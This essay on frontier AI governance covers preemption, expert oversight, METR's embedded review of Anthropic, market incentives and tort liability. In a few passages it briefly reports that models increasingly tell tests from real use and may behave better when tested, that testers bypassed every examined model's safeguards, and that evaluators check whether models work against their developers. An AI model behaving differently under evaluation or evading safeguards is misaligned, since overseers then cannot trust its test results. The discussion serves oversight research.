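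A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argue that people could lose control even of a system that shared their aims, if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Common standards would also keep companies from falling behind because they were cautious.

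To measure capability, OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the words that actually come next in a passage, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this simple measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI and Anthropic both want common rules, but only Anthropic's chief executive,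 Dario Amodei, says that they should be law.

### Preemption

Any federal law raises the question of whether it should preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. Companies would like one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, gives the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. In a debate that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he argued that such conflicts cost small businesses the most. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues from experience with earlier digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules defeats its own purpose.

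CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to the same analysis, 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 became law. Most such laws concern uses of AI like deepfakes or hiring. The few that regulate frontier developers impose similar requirements, so the cost of a patchwork is a much better argument for preempting rules on ordinary products than for preempting rules on frontier safety.

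Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will abolish state protections and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a House draft proposed a three-year freeze, which 203 state legislators opposed in a joint letter. One of them, Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah, says three years is a very long time in AI.

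The White House has influenced states without a preemption statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier AI. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the old law and before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Both measures had other opponents, so the federal pressure may not have decided either outcome.

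The compromise now under discussion is a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed. Amodei also wants a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would preserve an important source of leverage, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so one large state's rule may change the models available to the whole country.

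From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to advance most bills. If Trump vetoed one, as the political scientist Steven Cohen expects, overriding him would take at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming everyone voted. None of the three speakers in Keith's account predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

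### Laws are slower than AI

Even if Congress wanted to regulate AI, it might finish too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. Enforcement of those rules began more than five years after the proposal. Meanwhile, AI development is accelerating. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

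Supporters of regulation reply that a law can leave the details to an agency, which can then revise them quickly. The Commerce Department changed its chip rules in November 2026 without waiting for Congress. Regulators can also act quickly under existing laws, as Italy's privacy regulator did. But an administration can relax a rule just as quickly, as with the H200 approvals. Aircraft certification is also an imperfect guide for AI, because a new type of airliner typically takes five to nine years to certify and then flies for decades, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months.

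### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of harming start-ups by encouraging state laws. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a similar complaint by the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam about Amodei's November essay. He said that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

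Existing laws give little support to Sacks's charge. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. Amodei's plan also covers only frontier companies. It would keep them liable for the harm they cause and let states pass stricter rules, whereas a company seeking protection would normally want immunity and a single weak national rule. The industry is also divided, and AI money went to both sides in Alex Bores's primary.

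Le Pogam's version is harder to answer. A start-up that grows into a frontier developer would meet the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Pacing could also favour whoever is ahead when it begins, because the others would have less chance to catch up. Amodei could be sincere about the danger and still propose the rules that suit Anthropic best. The practical remedy is to judge each provision by what it does, and to look hardest at those that companies and their opponents would need to trade for each other. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines two such provisions, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

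### Governments that want to race

The case for regulation assumes that a government wants AI companies to be careful, but it may instead want the most powerful AI before its rivals get it. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and his administration opposed Utah's safety bill and punished Anthropic for refusing certain military uses. Le Pogam complains that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could shut it down.

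One reply is that a government isn't a single actor. Congress, the states and the courts can restrain a president who wants to race, and the leaders of both parties in the House support tighter chip rules against the administration's earlier policy. Even a government that wants to win has reasons to want AI it can control, because an agent that breaks into computers could break into the government's own. Amodei tries to reconcile winning with control by combining domestic rules with export controls, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. This could work for a delay of months, but it gives China another reason to distrust any agreement on pacing. The power to block models would also be dangerous if an official used it to reward allies, so Amodei's demand for a defined procedure is important.

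### What officials know

Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry, an argument he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also raises the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it has become too widespread to control easily. He proposes starting with disclosure, which shows officials where the dangers are, and adding narrower, stricter rules once the evidence is available.

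The sequence works only if somebody in government can interpret what companies disclose. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, opposes preemption and wants strong federal rules, yet he doubts that federal agencies have the necessary expertise. Schruers says legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a regulatory plan that OpenAI published in June, because some of the plan's most important obligations, such as evaluations for severe risks, depend on unstated prerequisites.

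Pachocki's doubts about perplexity show that measuring capability is a basic problem. A law that stops training at a certain level of capability needs a measure that officials can check themselves. For now, the companies they would regulate hold most of the data and employ most of the people who could design such a measure.

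## The case for expert governance

If the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, one remedy is to give outside specialists a formal role in governing AI, as advisers, verifiers or deciders. Advisers assess the evidence and leave the decisions to others, as the scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change do. Verifiers check whether a company's claims are true, as financial auditors do. Deciders use powers a legislature has delegated to them, as the officials who approve new medicines do.

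The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known case for advisers in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). He argued that officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem often don't know what their country's interests are, so they turn to specialists. If those specialists share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim, they can persuade a government to see its interests differently. Some then take posts in ministries and international bodies, which makes their influence last. Members of one network may also advise several governments, which then adopt compatible policies. Haas expected experts to have most influence when officials are uncertain and the experts agree.

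Rival companies don't trust each other, so a company that would slow down if its competitors did needs verifiers to confirm that they have. For this reason, Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators inside each company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Experts who have the power to decide can act on doubts that advisers could only report. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey kept the drug off the market because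 the law required her agency's consent before it could be sold. Mandatory testing might create a similar requirement for AI.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. New methods let biologists join DNA from different species and multiply it in bacteria. Berg's group worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from tumour viruses, might escape and infect people.

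Nobody could legally enforce the moratorium, but by Berg's account researchers everywhere observed it for the roughly seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. Safer experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones yet. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these rules into guidelines and could withdraw funding from institutions that broke them.

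The moratorium probably held because it was narrow and was expected to end soon. It covered a few kinds of experiment, so biologists could continue their other work. Few laboratories had mastered the methods, and scientists who broke the moratorium could hardly publish their results without revealing it. There were also no products to sell yet, and Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, didn't open until 1976. Scientists also had a personal reason to comply, since lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable for accidents.

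The moratorium had little lasting effect on when biologists did this work, but the scientists did change how they do it. Later experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. The practice of matching containment to risk, however, has lasted half a century.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC use by the end of the century.

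Haas treats this as a success for an expert network. Atmospheric scientists, and officials who agreed with them, pushed for stringent cuts from within the United States government and the United Nations Environment Programme. But the chemical industry also had commercial reasons to accept limits. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had worked on substitutes. These would cost more than CFCs, so it could expect to sell them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning, it promised to stop making CFCs. Because DuPont had both scientific and commercial reasons to act, it is difficult to say how much either would have influenced it alone.

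The protocol gave experts continuing influence. Governments must have panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. The governments can then tighten the cuts by a vote that binds every member without a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the technical panels, where engineers from the industries that used CFCs worked out how quickly those industries could stop using them. The treaty also kept offset low by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer had little to gain by moving to one of them.

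### What AI has in common with them

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | CFCs, from 1987 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A small number of laboratories | A small number of large producers | A small number of companies |
| What restraint cost | A delay to some research | Sales of a product with substitutes on the way | Possibly a company's place at the frontier |
| What experts agreed on | The need for caution | How the damage happens, but not how bad it would get | Some present dangers, but not the chance of catastrophe |
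| How to measure compliance | Inspect laboratories and published work | Count tonnes | No agreed measure |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of public grants, from 1976 | Loss of trade | Fines in some places |

The most useful similarity between AI and the CFC industry is that a few companies do nearly all the work, and AI companies depend on chips that governments can trace. The most serious difference is that DuPont could replace one gas with another, while a company that gives up a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell instead. Pacing would be easier than a ban in this respect, because companies could keep selling the models they already have.

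Adjustable targets seem the easiest feature for AI policy to copy, but a panel could revise limits on capability only if it could measure capability as reliably as tonnes of CFCs.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI's nearest equivalent to the ozone panels is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, which assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. One finding is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about policy to support it.

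AI's rapid progress makes it hard to keep even expert advice current. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had begun publishing updates between editions. In less than a year, the best systems had gone from answering about 5% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists, to about 25%.

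It is hard to name a decision that the report changed. Haas's theory suggests that this is because some contributors disagree about AI's worst risks. Officials are uncertain about AI, but they can't work out what to do from a summary of that disagreement. The report may still spare governments from arguing over basic facts when they negotiate.

### The UK AI Security Institute

In 2023, the United Kingdom hired technical specialists to test models itself. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, though doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from about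 ten minutes to more than seven hours.

Some of this work has changed products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and that some had led to engineering fixes. These fixes demanded little of OpenAI and spared it embarrassment, so they don't show how a company would respond if the institute advised it not to release a model.

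### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a harder test of verification because the findings were awkward for the company. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access to their models. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence either way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism seems to have led to at least some rewriting.

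Anthropic then let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. From mid-August to late October, METR analysed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

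The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Staff who used the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to reconcile with overall progress that only roughly doubled, unless staff overrated themselves or something else held the research back. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data came in.

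METR also corrected what Anthropic had told the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

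Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is self-serving but could be true, because rivals might copy Anthropic's methods if they learned exactly how it had sped up its research.

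On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI reports that he wanted to hold the company to a higher safety standard and that no specific incident prompted the delay. METR's report, published on 5 November, may have made the decision easier, but Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, before METR finished it.

### Embedded evaluators

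The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would go beyond occasional reviews like this one. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, as happened before the break-in at Hugging Face. Much of the risk also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company monitors every use. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, wanted to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasons are still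 good.

Anthropic has come closest to keeping its promise. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

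Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with decades of practice. Evaluators who must keep up with a company's internal documents while designing their own tests will leave a lot unread.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, and Goodfire and Transluce, which both study the inner workings of models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking among other things whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. Goodfire will report mainly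 to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that temporary, selected access doesn't amount to the employee-level access Altman promised.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

All of these evaluators work at the invitation of the company they examine. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much this can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal standard, and the plants then polluted less.

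Two California bills address different parts of this problem. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version of the bill gave developers of certified systems some protection against lawsuits over injury and property damage. Private certification could bring more expertise into oversight than a state agency could hire, but certifiers might be lenient to win customers. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, limit their conflicts of interest and give the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill became law in 2025, so they placed no legal requirements on the evaluators' agreements.

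METR avoids the simplest conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it would lose its best source of evidence if Anthropic stopped inviting it. Unlike a central fund, a law could solve this by giving evaluators a right of entry and letting someone other than the company choose them.

Government agencies can become dependent too. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

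### Experts who disagree

Haas's theory depends on experts agreeing, and AI experts don't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds similar, the date was 2116. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among forecasters with outstanding records was 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

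Those forecasts are old for this field, but newer evidence hasn't produced agreement. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, after METR's review, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found it plausible that the company's research would be almost completely automated by the end of 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

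Experts can disagree about the size of a danger and still agree on a precaution, as the biologists at Asilomar did. Ozone scientists also revised their estimates sharply. The American National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, and in 1984 it lowered the estimate to 2 to 4%. Governments still signed a treaty three years later. But those scientists agreed that chlorine destroys ozone, whereas AI researchers dispute whether future systems would escape human control at all. Agreement on narrower matters, such as reporting incidents or measuring how fast research is accelerating, is more realistic, and METR's review shows that measurement can at least be attempted.

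### Whose risk it is

Even if experts agreed that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, they would have no special authority to decide whether its benefits justified the risk, because that depends on what people value and who bears the harm. The organisers of the Asilomar conference mostly confined it to laboratory safety and left out the ethics of genetic engineering and its use in weapons. Nearly everyone with a vote was a scientist who wanted the research to continue.

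Cambridge, Massachusetts, found a way to involve the public. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments, the city council halted such work and appointed a panel of residents from outside the field. They questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Legislators could divide the work on AI similarly, by setting the level of risk they will accept and asking specialists whether a model exceeds it. The ozone panels work in roughly this way, advising governments, which then vote.

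### No power to stop a release

METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish its findings but not halt a training run. Kelsey could hold up thalidomide's approval for as long as she found the evidence inadequate, but a company can carry on even if an embedded evaluator thinks its model is too dangerous.

If officials had the blocking power that Amodei proposes, they would use the verifier's findings as evidence for their decisions. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator whose report could stop their project, and companies would fight harder over what evaluators see. Having separate organisations do the verifying and the deciding, as Amodei's plan allows, would reduce these problems but not remove them.

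Until then, verifiers have to rely on other people to act on what they publish. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version of METR's report. Investors could ask to see an evaluator's findings before buying shares, and insurers could refuse to cover a company that won't admit inspectors.

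## The case for market incentives

Investors and insurers can put pressure on an AI company because it needs their money. Supporters of market incentives want to use that dependence much more widely. Companies already choose what to build largely based on what customers will pay for and what investors will finance. For example, they work hard on models that write software because businesses pay well for them. If safer models earned more, or dangerous ones cost their makers more, companies would build different models without anyone ordering them to.

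This approach also requires officials to know less. A regulator who requires a particular safety test has to know that the test works, whereas a legislature that makes companies pay for the harm they cause can leave them to find the cheapest way of preventing it. Prices can also change faster than statutes, since insurers can adjust their premiums when a danger turns out to be larger or smaller than people thought. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers this advantage important for a technology that develops as quickly as AI.

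### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders believe that markets can already reward caution. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or reputation. He encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters.

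The best public evidence for the race is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so Anthropic's rivals might have written theirs anyway. A framework also costs little to write compared with holding back a profitable model. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI* reports that Anthropic took extra time over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, after its safety team warned days before the planned release that the model might help people make biological weapons. The model turned out to be less dangerous than the team had feared. It isn't evident that any rival later delayed a model because Anthropic had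 done so.

Customers reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank won't buy a chatbot that invents facts, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix that fault. This matters a great deal to Anthropic, which earned most of its 2025 revenue from businesses that built its models into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). But a business that buys a coding model gains almost nothing from work that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a virus. Trout therefore expects competition to reduce accidents that hurt customers, but to do much less about rare catastrophes that hurt everyone else. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers said society should prioritize safety research more than it does.

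Amodei hopes Anthropic's commercial weight will help it influence the rest of the industry, which gives the company a reason to keep its models among the most capable. But according to thezvi, Amodei admits that a company can also lead a race to the top from second place. If so, for the strategy to work, Anthropic must be large enough for rivals to notice but doesn't have to push the frontier forward.

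### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest offering on record, which raised $81 billion. The company must now publish quarterly accounts and disclose its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them about safety. They can also sell their shares at once if growth disappoints them. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives them some legal protection if they accept slower growth.

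On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. The rise does not show that investors reward caution, because they had many other reasons to buy that day. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indices, so funds that track those indices had to buy the shares. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) reports that several banks had just recommended the shares, with price targets of up to $135, and also credits Amodei's safety proposals with reassuring some investors. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions rumours of strong November sales and reports of a coming announcement about encryption.

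The price was also moving sharply without any news about safety. It opened at $111.50 on the first day and fell to $73.85 six days later. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports a rise of roughly 11% on the Friday before the announcement. On 3 December the shares gained another 8.3%. Economists usually isolate the effect of one piece of news by subtracting the movement of similar shares on the same day and comparing the remainder with the share's normal fluctuations. Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, so nobody knew what its normal fluctuations were. Even if the delay did move the price, the reason might have had little to do with safety, because investors could have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead.

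Some of Anthropic's largest shareholders will be unable to punish it by selling their shares. The company joins the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December, and the bank JPMorgan expects index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of its shares, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Those funds must hold the shares however Anthropic behaves, so they can influence it only by voting and by talking to its managers. They have more reason to favour caution than an investor who owns only AI shares, because they also own shares in a hundred or more other companies that an AI disaster could damage.

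### Negligence and strict liability

Liability makes harm to outsiders expensive for the company that causes it. The relevant law is tort law, under which people can sue for injuries and losses that others cause them. Most claims depend on negligence, so the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this in 1947. If a precaution costs B and would reduce the probability of a loss L by ΔP, leaving it out is negligent when

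B < ΔP × L.

Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare a company's conduct with what is normal in its industry. If no AI company takes an expensive precaution, a victim will find it hard to show that one of them should have.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of using tort law against catastrophic AI risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of such activities, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable precautions can ignore the remaining danger, because someone else will bear the loss. Strict liability puts that loss on the company, which affects whether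 it releases a model at all.

Other scholars would use tort law only to fill gaps until officials write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on people who don't share their profits. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if the higher cost of insuring against injury outweighs their gain in safety. This objection is probably stronger for everyday injuries, which victims' own insurance often covers, than for catastrophes that such insurance would exclude.

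### The judgment-proof problem

No court can make a company pay more than it has. A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the full harm it might cause, and liability then gives it too little reason to be careful. Suppose an AI company has assets of $100 billion and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution would reduce the risk to 0.5%. The expected gains are

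for society: (0.01 − 0.005) × $1 trillion = $5 billion

for the company: (0.01 − 0.005) × $100 billion = $0.5 billion.

If the precaution costs $2 billion, society would gain $3 billion overall, but the company would lose $1.5 billion. The company counts only a tenth of the benefit because its assets are a tenth of the possible harm. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the possible harm were that large, the same company would count less than 1% of the benefit.

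Negligence can give a company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. If courts could reliably identify the right precautions, a company that took them would owe nothing under negligence. It would save its whole expected payment of $1 billion, twice what it would save under strict liability. That is still only a fifth of what society would gain, and courts probably lack the knowledge this requires.

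Trout thinks other people have exaggerated the problem. He argues that firms like Google and Microsoft could easily pay a liability of $20 billion, which is roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. He expects the race for market share and founders' overconfidence to distort decisions more. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the harm. In the example above, a company with $100 billion would take full account of a $20 billion accident but not of a trillion-dollar one. A high valuation wouldn't help it much either. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion on 30 November, but few would buy new shares in a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

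One remedy is to make other AI companies pay what the responsible one can't. The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs, called shared residual liability, copies the associations through which American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. If four rivals with $100 billion each covered the unpaid liability of the company in the example, the precaution would save them $2 billion in total. They would then have a reason to watch the company and press it to take care, although competition normally gives them a reason to hope it cuts corners and fails. But the rule would also make careful companies pay for a reckless one, and the leaders could use it to argue for keeping newcomers out.

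### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil points out that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. When a smaller accident showed that a company had been running such a risk, a court would add punitive damages for that risk.

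In the example, the company's assets cover $100 billion of the possible harm. The other $900 billion is uncovered, and at a 1% annual risk that is an expected $9 billion a year. Suppose the same weakness in the company's models also has a 20% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. Punitive damages of $45 billion for each accident would cost the company an expected $9 billion a year. If the precaution halves both risks, the company saves $4.5 billion a year in expected punitive damages and $0.5 billion in expected payments for the catastrophe. The total saving of $5 billion equals the reduction in expected harm from the catastrophe.

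The scheme depends on small accidents being fairly common. If the chance of a small accident were 5% a year, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the company couldn't pay. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly for dangers that come with little warning, and he doubts that any politically viable policy would do much about them.

A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. If it halved only the small accidents, it would save $4.5 billion in expected damages while society gained just $10 million. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened and how each precaution would change it. Officials were supposed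 to avoid that kind of judgement by relying on market incentives, and judges are no better equipped to make it.

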